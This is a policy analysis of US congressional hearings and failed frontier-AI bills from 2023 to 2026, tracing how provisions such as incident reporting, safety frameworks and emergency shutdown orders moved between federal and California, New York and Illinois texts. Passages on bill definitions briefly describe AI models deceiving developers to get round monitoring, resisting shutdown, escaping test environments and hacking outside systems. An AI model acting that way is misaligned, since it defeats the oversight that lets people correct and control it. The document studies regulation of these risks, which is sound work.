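The table below applies the coding rules to the six hearings in Leach's study and the June 2025 hearing. The borderline safety advocates are Marcus, who was at least as worried about unreliable systems and misinformation, and Toner, who worked on AI policy more generally. The company staff category covers current employees of any AI company, including Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who testified in September 2024.

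| Year | Hearings | Witnesses | Clear safety advocates | With borderline cases | AI company staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 9 | 2 (Bengio, Russell) | 3 | 5 |
| 2024 | 3 | 12 | 1 (Saunders) | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 (Beall) | 1 | 1 |

Across the seven hearings, ten witnesses were company staff and four were clear safety advocates. Beall is the hardest to classify. He warned about superintelligence in the strongest terms, but he also wanted deregulation and faster deployment of American AI. Another coder could reasonably classify him as a China hawk, which would leave no safety advocates among the 2025 witnesses.

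These hearings are a poor sample of what Congress heard. Blumenthal's subcommittee was unusually interested in frontier AI, and the table includes the 2025 hearing because a safety advocate is known to have testified there. Of all the witnesses in Stanford HAI's totals, at least 2 of 131 in 2023 (1.5%) and at least 1 of 102 in 2025 (1.0%) were safety advocates. The true shares may be higher, because the table doesn't cover every witness. The 2023 share is probably still well below the 22% in Blumenthal's first three hearings, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

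A longer list of hearings, from an unofficial online tracker called *Hearings*, helps only a little. It has 40 entries from March 2025 to May 2026. The tracker includes any meeting with AI in the title or the committee's name, so one entry is a hearing about the stone slab industry. AI appears to be the main subject of 25 entries, 12 from 2025 and 13 from the first four months of 2026. Six of the 25 belong to one House series on preparing workers and schools for AI, and four are about competition with China. No listed title refers to catastrophic risk, superintelligence or frontier models.

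The tracker lists hearing titles but not witnesses, and its coverage is partial by its own description. It omits the June 2025 hearing with Beall and Clark. It also lists no hearings for the week of 22 September 2025, although *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists four AI hearings that week. At Leach's average of 3.5 witnesses a hearing, Stanford HAI's count of 102 witnesses would imply about 29 hearings in 2025, more than twice as many as the tracker lists. Since the tracker stops in May 2026, it can't show whether committees called safety advocates to testify after that summer's incidents at AI companies.

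### Did members choose witnesses who already agreed with them?

If chairs invited people who already agreed with them, a witness count measures members' earlier opinions and the testimony had no effect on them.

At one of the four hearings in Akin Gump's summary, the House Judiciary Committee's AI subcommittee discussed overriding state AI laws. Its chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said it was "perhaps the last" hearing before a markup. The three Republican witnesses came from R Street, the University of Texas and the Stimson Center. A count by affiliation would record two think-tank analysts and an academic, the kinds of witness that Ban, Park and You associate with expert analysis, but it would not show that all three argued for preemption.

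The July 2023 hearing is a better test for the safety advocates, who had two of the three seats. If Blumenthal had simply picked people who agreed with him, he should already have shared their main views. He plausibly did on licences, since he had heard the idea from Altman in May. But he clearly disagreed with Bengio and Russell about a pause, so he was willing to invite people whose best-known proposal he thought unrealistic. Their testimony doesn't seem to have changed his mind, because his framework that September didn't include a pause.

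The simplest form of the objection is therefore wrong, but nothing in this case suggests that the testimony moved Blumenthal towards anything he didn't already favour. If a draft of his framework from before 25 July already contained licences and audits, the testimony can't have been the source of either. The advocates might still have helped him persuade colleagues, since public calls for licences from well-known scientists would help his case. Other senators citing Bengio or Russell when they explained their support would be evidence of this.

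Members can also hear a scientist's warning outside a hearing. In 2024 Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress shouldn't ignore existential risk while thoughtful people worried about it, according to Wasil and Durgin. He named one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google the year before and wasn't a witness at any of the seven hearings counted.

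## The frontier bills that failed and where each one stopped

Sponsoring a bill commits a senator to more than warning about AI at a hearing does. The bill shows which companies its sponsors want to regulate, which agency would police them and how many colleagues will sign on. The table covers the main proposals from 2023 to early December 2026. Only the Thune–Klobuchar bill got through a committee, and it had the least to do with frontier models.

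| Proposal | What it covers | Main duties | Agency | Link to safety advocates | Furthest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Licences, audits, incident reports | New independent body | Similar to requests by Bengio and Russell, but also to Altman's | Framework only |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (Thune, Klobuchar), November 2023 | AI in important decisions or critical infrastructure | Transparency reports, risk assessments, self-certification | Commerce | Weak, since it regulates uses | Senate committee approval, July 2024 |
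| Romney-led framework, April 2024 | Models above 10^26 training operations with broad or dangerous uses | Notice of training, licence before release | Left open | Shares the idea of licences, but omits loss of control | Framework, then the bill below |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney and others), December 2024 | Frontier models, advanced chips, cloud computing | Safety review before release | New office in Commerce | As above | Introduction |
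| Responsible Advanced AI Act, April 2024 | Models in tiers, largely by computing power | Licences, liability, emergency shutdown | New agency | Center for AI Policy wrote it | No sponsor in Congress |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal), September 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release | Energy | Tests for loss of control, their main concern | Introduction; sponsors asked for a floor vote |
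| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan), July 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; extra duties for richer developers | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Commerce | Some advocates welcomed it, others fought the override of state laws | Referral to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Nathaniel Moran), July 2026 | The most advanced systems | A working shutdown mechanism; obedience to emergency orders | Homeland Security | Similar to Bengio's 2023 request for an off-switch | Introduction |
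| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar), September 2026 | Systems with listed capabilities, such as resisting shutdown | No release of superintelligence; a pause on advanced development | New agency | Close to what ControlAI and MIRI want | Introduction in both chambers |

The Center for AI Policy's model bill is the only one of these texts that we know safety advocates wrote. For most of the others, the only link to advocates is that members proposed something similar to what advocates wanted.

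### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted companies to get a licence before building models as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, or using AI for sensitive purposes such as face recognition. Their framework didn't say how capable a model had to be to count as "sophisticated", the point companies would have fought over most. The senators never introduced a licensing bill.

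John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote a bill that regulated AI according to its use. Companies that used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have to submit reports to the Commerce Department. Companies that used it in the most sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure, would have to assess the risks and certify that they met the department's standards. Developers of even the most powerful models would have few obligations under the bill until someone used the models for one of those purposes.

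The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Thune became majority leader the following January. According to Roll Call, he and Klobuchar were still working on a successor in September 2026 and hadn't released its text.

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote his framework on weapons threats with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. Under it, a developer would need a licence to release a covered model, on terms that depended on the model's risk. A low-risk model might be released to everyone, and a riskier one only to vetted customers.

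Romney and his colleagues turned this into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which they introduced on 19 December 2024. The bill's table of contents lists a new AI Safety Review Office and sections on frontier models, chips and rented computing power. The 118th Congress had fifteen days left, and Romney was retiring.

The Center for AI Policy went furthest that year by drafting a complete law. The draft would have created an agency to license the most powerful models and given officials emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. The group offered it to congressional offices, but no member introduced it.

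### Testing, shutdown and a ban

Blumenthal and Hawley asked for less in 2025 than they had in 2023. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department programme that would test them for dangers including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". In September 2026 the pair asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that recent hacking by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

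The AI Kill Switch Act addresses what happens after something goes wrong. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Homeland Security Department could then order developers to use that ability, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

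*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, who had asked witnesses for reform ideas in May 2023, planned to introduce a similar measure in mid-September 2026.

The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria in the bill's definition include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. AI agents had already broken into outside systems that summer, so how much the ban covers depends heavily on whether a model has to meet every criterion or only some.

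Other Democrats have built on the bill. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill, was planning a bill to prohibit models capable of it until Congress had put a list of safeguards in place.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

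The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bills that members introduced. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold that the Future of Life Institute had proposed in 2024. Its duties accumulate with a developer's size over the previous three years:

- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, and report serious incidents to the government.
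- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed outside body to assess them continuously and report at least every six months.

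A safety framework is a company's own plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would have to say what level of capability the company considers dangerous, how the company tests for that level, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the minimum that each framework must cover.

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had a single review of whether a company's framework was good enough and whether the company was following it. The sponsors then split this review into an annual audit, which checks whether the company is following its framework, and a continuous assessment of whether the framework is good enough. Companies in the middle tier kept only the audit, which a company with a weak framework could pass.

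Even the harder test is lenient, because assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a very profitable or useful model could pass despite substantial risk. In 2023, safety advocates asked for a stricter standard, proof of safety. If the assessors recommend changes, the company has 14 days to respond, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting them. The Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections mandatory.

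The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Examples include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies would initially decide whether an agent that left its test environment counts.

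The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company uses only internally, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided there was no time.
2. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case.
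3. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April, or earlier if the Secretary had decided the case and a week had passed.
4. Before it lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The restrictions could therefore continue until mid-July.
5. After that, each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Courts couldn't review the provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

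This is close to the power to stop unsafe systems that all four advocates requested at the Senate forums and that the senators left out of their roadmap. But the bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders and limit the president's discretion.

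The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models below the threshold, the law would not cover them until Congress amended it.

### Three versions of the override

For three years, the June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal transparency and auditing duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

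The July bill overrides less state law than the draft did, but its override has no time limit. States could not impose their own duties on AI developers for public disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the override targets. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce their ordinary laws. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies for penalties. In September Roll Call described the override as lasting three years, which was true only of the draft.

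Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed both versions. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the sponsors with addressing some complaints about the draft, but objects that the override would start at once while the system of outside assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support this objection. Companies would have a year to publish a framework, and very large developers wouldn't need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one, long after California's law had lost its force.

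The group also complained that the sponsors had dropped the draft's whistleblower protections and that developers would still make the initial decision to release a risky model.

Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, it would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. These changes address the main objection from safety advocates and many Democrats, but they remove most of what Obernolte and the industry had gained from the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to them by 1 December.

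### Why each one stopped

Most of these proposals faced several obstacles. The next table shows where each one stopped and which obstacle it would probably have met next. The third column is a judgement.

| Proposal | Where it stopped | Likely next obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The sponsors wrote no licensing bill | Few senators supported licences |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | The Senate never voted on it | Republican leaders in the House |
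| Romney's framework and bill | He introduced the bill fifteen days before the Congress ended | His retirement |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | No member sponsored it | Few senators supported licences |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate leaders didn't schedule a vote | The president |
| FRONTIER Act | Neither House committee had reported voting on it | State laws, then the president |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House leaders planned no action before the election | The president |
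| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Republican majorities | The president |

President Trump's opposition explains much of the failure in 2026. He called warnings about AI a hoax, and Speaker Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. But Trump's opposition doesn't explain the failures of 2023 and 2024, when President Biden was willing to impose reporting duties on frontier developers by executive order. Those proposals failed because their sponsors hadn't written a bill, started too late or couldn't get a floor vote.

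Senators often blamed a lack of time. In September 2026 John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, cited the tight schedule and other priorities. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed to unfinished work on the budget and election security and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?", according to Stanciuc.

Lack of floor time is a weak explanation by itself, because leaders find time for bills they expect to pass, as the Senate did for the permitting bill in November 2026. Time was short for the AI bills because they lacked the votes. Thune, who decides what the Senate votes on, wasn't sure that his own AI bill would get any traction.

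Committee jurisdiction had a more definite effect. The bills would have given the main power to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or a new agency, each overseen by different committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so a second chair could slow it down.

Trahan also defended her choice of Commerce on the merits, saying it would keep AI safety in public view instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus", Roll Call reported. Lieu, who wanted Homeland Security to have the shutdown power, privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, according to Solender. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee, but he lost the race for Democratic leader to Schumer on 1 December.

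Disagreement over state laws was the hardest obstacle for the FRONTIER Act, because each solution drove away supporters the sponsors needed. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented a single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups backed the June draft, while critics of its override of state laws included Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Lieu, who had run the House task force with Obernolte, joined other House Democrats in saying the draft couldn't be a basis for productive dialogue.

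Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so any bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. The privacy bills had failed over a similar bargain.

Safety advocates were also divided over the FRONTIER Act. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, called it a "positive step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted large changes to the bill, and groups seeking a halt had little reason to campaign for it because it would let development continue.

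These divisions probably mattered less than the others. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the AFL-CIO's president opposing the override in much the same terms as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, so united safety groups would still have faced opposition from organised labour. A united front might have brought the bill more Democratic co-sponsors, but Trump still wouldn't have signed it.

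The record partly supports the sceptical view that the most burdensome duties are dropped first. The only bill to clear a committee would have let companies certify themselves. Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 included licences for developers, but none of the bills from 2025 and 2026 did. The emergency powers and the ban don't fit this pattern, since both are at least as severe as a licence, but neither has had a committee vote.

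### Telling a serious bill from a signal

Members also introduce bills to take a position, please supporters or start an argument. Anyone judging the advocates' influence needs to know which kind of bill they influenced, because a clause in a bill that nobody is trying to pass is worth less. Several signs help:

- **Committee seats.** A sponsor on the committee that controls a bill can press the chair for a markup. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, notes that four of the bill's six original sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce.
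- **Support from the party in control.** Three of those six were Republicans when Republicans ran the House. The Sanders–Casar bill's lead sponsors were an independent allied with the Democrats and a Democrat.
- **Working parts.** A bill meant to operate as law has deadlines, penalties, appeals and a named official. The FRONTIER Act specifies which court would hear a challenge to an emergency order.
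- **Concessions.** Sponsors who want to pass a bill give things up. Between June and July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override and dropped most of the draft's 269 pages, including its sections on the workforce and research.
- **Timing.** A bill introduced in the last two weeks of a Congress isn't meant to pass in that Congress.

By these signs, the FRONTIER Act was the most serious attempt at a frontier law. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The Sanders–Casar bill was mainly a signal, although companion bills in both chambers usually show serious intent. Romney's bill was complete and detailed but came too late, which suggests he meant to leave a text for other senators.

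The AI Risk Evaluation Act is harder to classify. Its sponsors come from both parties and wrote to leaders asking for a vote, but any senator can send such a letter with little effort. Actions that demand more of a sponsor are more reliable signs, and a press release is among the least demanding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* advertised praise from a "broad coalition" within a week of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, while ARI was publishing its objections.

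Bills meant mainly to signal a position can still matter to safety advocates, even if they don't pass. El-Sayed's plan, for example, builds on the Sanders–Casar bill. A proposed ban may also make audits look moderate, though it could equally help opponents portray all AI regulation as extreme.

A bill's purpose can also change. In July the FRONTIER Act had a Republican lead sponsor and needed to win over a Republican House. If Trahan goes ahead with her revision alone, it has almost no chance of passing before the 119th Congress ends, and it becomes an opening offer to the Democratic House that follows. The revised text would be closer to what safety advocates asked for but would have less Republican support than the original.

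## Tracing provisions from failed bills into later laws and proposals

A member of Congress can copy a section of a failed bill into a larger one, a state legislature can enact it, and a president can put the same idea into an executive order. Political scientists look for such borrowing with text-reuse analysis. A manual version of this analysis suggests that the drafters of the FRONTIER Act took much more from state laws than from earlier federal bills.

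### How text-reuse analysis works

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used the method to find out where the Affordable Care Act, the health care law of 2010, came from. The law had almost no history of its own, because the Senate had inserted it into a bill about mortgage help for military personnel. The researchers compared it with the other bills of the same Congress, a collection of 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills. A search of this kind has five steps:

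1. Split each bill into sections, since drafters usually put one proposal in each. This produced 119,704 sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs, which a quick filter reduced to about 1.6 million.
2. Find ten identical words in a row and extend the match in both directions. The score rises with each character that agrees and falls with each one that doesn't, and the match ends when there are too many differences. The procedure comes from genetics and tolerates small edits.
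3. Discard boilerplate, the standard clauses that appear in many unrelated bills. The researchers labelled 3,400 matches by hand and trained software to recognise it. They also kept only matches that included "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", because they wanted text that gives someone a power or a duty.
4. Put the remaining matches in order of date, since nobody can copy a text that doesn't exist yet.
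5. Check for a common source. Two bills may match because both sponsors copied a third document, or because they introduced the same text together.

Wilkerson and colleagues tested the software against their own labels. It found 97% of the genuine matches, but only 65% of the matches it flagged were genuine. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, so the researchers labelled another 2,000 matches to improve the software.

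Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72%) matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law. About a quarter had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. One match was a requirement that employers give nursing mothers time to express milk, which Senator Jeff Merkley had proposed in a bill that never left committee. Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored the same proposal in the House, later confirmed on her website that the provision came from their bill. Her confirmation helps because Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that matching text can't prove where an idea came from.

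In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Casas, Denny and Wilkerson counted hitchhiker provisions as successes for the members who first proposed them. Counted this way, lawmaking looked more productive, less partisan and less dependent on senior members than it does when only standalone laws are counted. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* suggests that hitchhikers attract less attention and so may be judged more on their merits. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group, describes a later study covering 30 years that found more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

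The health care study compared bills within a single Congress. AI proposals have moved between two Congresses and several state legislatures, so the same design would miss most of the borrowing described below. *Text as Policy* tests the method on state bills, and *Using Ideas As My Maps*, from Duke University, extends it to trace ideas from hearing testimony into bills.

### Six provisions side by side

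For the AI provisions, a match is copied text if the wording is too long or too unusual for two drafters to have written it independently. It is a shared idea if the two texts would do roughly the same thing in different words, and a coincidence if they are no more similar than we would expect anyway.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 (September 2025): "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | FRONTIER Act (July 2026): the same words | Copied text |
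| Public safety frameworks | SB 53: "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | FRONTIER Act: the same words | Copied text |
| Incident reporting | SB 53: "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls" | FRONTIER Act: "deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the controls" | Copied text |
| Testing by a federal body | Romney's bill (December 2024): an official "may prohibit deployment" after a review | Executive order (June 2026): developers can volunteer models for assessment | Shared idea |
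| Whistleblower protection | SB 53: a ban on retaliation and an anonymous way to raise concerns | June 2026 draft: a ban on retaliation; FRONTIER Act: nothing | Shared idea |
| Study of AGI or superintelligence | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025): study the potential "to reach artificial superintelligence" | Defence law for fiscal 2026 (December 2025): a Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Coincidence |

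Fines are a clearer example of coincidence, since lawmakers like round numbers. Romney's bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use the figure of $1 million, but it is the maximum daily fine in Romney's bill, the minimum daily fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the maximum fine per violation in SB 53.

### Did the FRONTIER Act's drafters copy California?

The definition of catastrophic risk in the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published closely matches the one in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state law in a database of AI legislation. The first 36 words are identical. A billion dollars is then written differently, and the next 21 words match. Both definitions go on to list the same three dangers in the same order, followed by the same three exceptions. The federal drafters added cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaced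 "expert-level assistance" with assistance that isn't publicly available.

The failed federal bills can't have been the source. Romney's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), doesn't define catastrophic risk. It would have had officials judge how far a model increased the danger from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats above a "baseline risk", meaning what someone could do without the model. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets no death threshold, and its term "adverse AI incident" covers harm to civil liberties and labour markets as well as loss of control.

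The dates also suggest California as the source, since SB 53 became law eight months before the first federal draft. An earlier version of SB 53, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at 100 people and used the terms "large developer" and "foundation model". The FRONTIER Act uses the enacted law's threshold of 50 people and its terms "frontier developer" and "frontier model", so its drafters must have worked from the final text or from something based on it.

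The definitions in the June draft could have come from New York's or Illinois's law. Both laws have similar definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the draft with the three state laws. Either way, the definitions would trace back to a state law. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also calls all three laws "closely related" to the federal bill, so the sponsors clearly knew them.

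The evidence on the public frameworks is about as strong. Besides the shared wording in the table, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list most of the topics a framework must cover in the same order, from industry standards to internal governance. Romney's bill would have had developers follow federal standards on testing and cybersecurity, and Hawley and Blumenthal's would have had them submit their models to the government, but neither would have made companies publish a framework.

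The sponsors had a practical reason to copy state law, since a bill meant to replace SB 53 had to cover the same subjects. The copying therefore doesn't show that the people who campaigned for SB 53 had persuaded either sponsor.

California could also borrow from federal law in the future. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking federal definitions into account. If a later California text matches a federal law, anyone tracing the provision would need to check which came first.

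### What changed between June and July

The sponsors' revisions are better evidence of their sources than the final bill, because they show what the drafters added and removed. The state and June entries in this table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison and the text of SB 53.

| Feature | California | New York and Illinois | June draft | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
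| Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model deceiving its developer counts as an incident | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must file ownership details | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes in Illinois | Yes | No |

The sponsors changed five of the six features, and four of the changes brought the bill closer to the laws of New York, Illinois or both. They seem to have started with California's deadline and then switched to the shorter one used by New York and Illinois.

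Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the improvements, according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press releases. This is one of the few public statements by a member of Congress that connects advocates to changes in a frontier bill. But he doesn't say which groups or changes he meant, and members often thank people generously in press releases. The changes also didn't all favour the advocates. Requiring harm to come from a single incident narrows the bill, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the loss of the whistleblower section.

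### Incident reporting

The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents has the same four items as the list in California's SB 53, in the same order. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The stricter federal version drops that condition, so a company would have to report an escaped model even if it did no damage.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline probably comes from SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In both texts, the 72 hours would start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. California allows outside groups to be official sponsors of bills, and SB 1047's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode. The shared phrase is therefore the clearest sign that the FRONTIER Act borrowed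 from a text that safety advocates helped to produce.

The shared 72-hour deadline is only weak evidence of SB 1047's influence, because the deadline was already common and federal drafters could easily have chosen it without the bill. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack. That law also suggests that a reporting duty may accomplish little until officials settle its terms. Four years after it passed, the government still had no agreed definition of an incident serious enough to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

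### Testing by a federal body

Under Romney's bill, companies would have had to run a government-designed test and submit the results before releasing a model. An Under Secretary of Commerce would then have had 90 days to review any model the Under Secretary chose, and could have prohibited its release. Officials could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so the bill did not address advocates' concerns about loss of control. The Center for AI Policy nonetheless "strongly commends" the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. This endorsement came after the bill's introduction, so it isn't evidence that the group helped write it.

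Hawley and Blumenthal's staff seem to have copied wording from Romney's bill, which neither senator had sponsored. Both bills define deploying a model as acting to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". The two bills may instead have taken the wording from another source.

Their system of review differs from Romney's, though. Their Energy Department programme would run the tests itself, some of them classified, and cover loss of control and "scheming behavior", meaning an AI system's attempts to deceive the people in charge of it. A company could not release a model without taking part, but the department would have no explicit power to reject a model that did badly. A search for matching text would find the definition that connects the two bills but miss this difference.

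According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for certain developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Both bills came earlier and had an overlapping purpose, so they could have influenced the order. But officials could have had the idea without them, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024, four months before Romney introduced his bill, to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

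The order also lets developers refuse to take part, which neither Senate bill would have allowed. Even if the bills inspired the order, the advocates who supported mandatory testing got only a government office ready to receive models from willing companies. That office might make a later mandate easier to carry out, but it could also give Congress a reason not to pass one.

### Whistleblowers and the study of AGI

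Whistleblower protection shows a weakness of the automated method. Wilkerson and colleagues treat it as boilerplate, along with clauses that create commissions or require reports, because such clauses usually matter little to a bill's main purpose. Their software would have discarded it, and probably the studies of AGI as well. Yet these can be central requests for safety advocates, since employees are often the only people outside management who know what a company's tests have found.

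SB 53 and Illinois's law require frontier developers to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. The June draft banned retaliation but included neither requirement, and the July bill dropped the subject. Many federal laws already ban retaliation against employees who report violations, so the draft's ban is weak evidence that it borrowed from anyone. Chuck Grassley had also proposed a bill on AI whistleblowers more than a year before the draft.

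The defence law for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must consider systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, and propose how the department should adopt them and manage the risks. Its report to Congress is due in early 2027. No other federal statute from the period deals directly with the prospect of AGI. Congress passed the committee provision as a small part of a must-pass bill, as the studies of hitchhikers would lead us to expect.

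Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a study of superintelligence less than three months before the defence law, but it only slightly resembles the law's Pentagon steering committee. Their programme would have tested companies' models and given Congress options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", whereas the steering committee deals with the military's own use of AI. The armed services committees had also approved their drafts of the defence bill in July 2025, two months before the senators introduced their bill. If either draft already included the steering committee, the senators' bill can't have been its source.

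The 2024 Senate roadmap is a more plausible source, because it asked committees to define AGI and assess its risks, and Mike Rounds, who helped write it, also worked on AI in defence. In that case, the defence committee would be a shared idea that began in the Senate forums, where safety advocates had spoken. A dated draft of the provision or a statement from Rounds's staff could settle whether it came from the roadmap.

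### What a match is worth

Copied text shows that a drafter used an earlier document. Crediting safety advocates also requires evidence that they shaped that document and that the drafter wouldn't have found a similar provision elsewhere.

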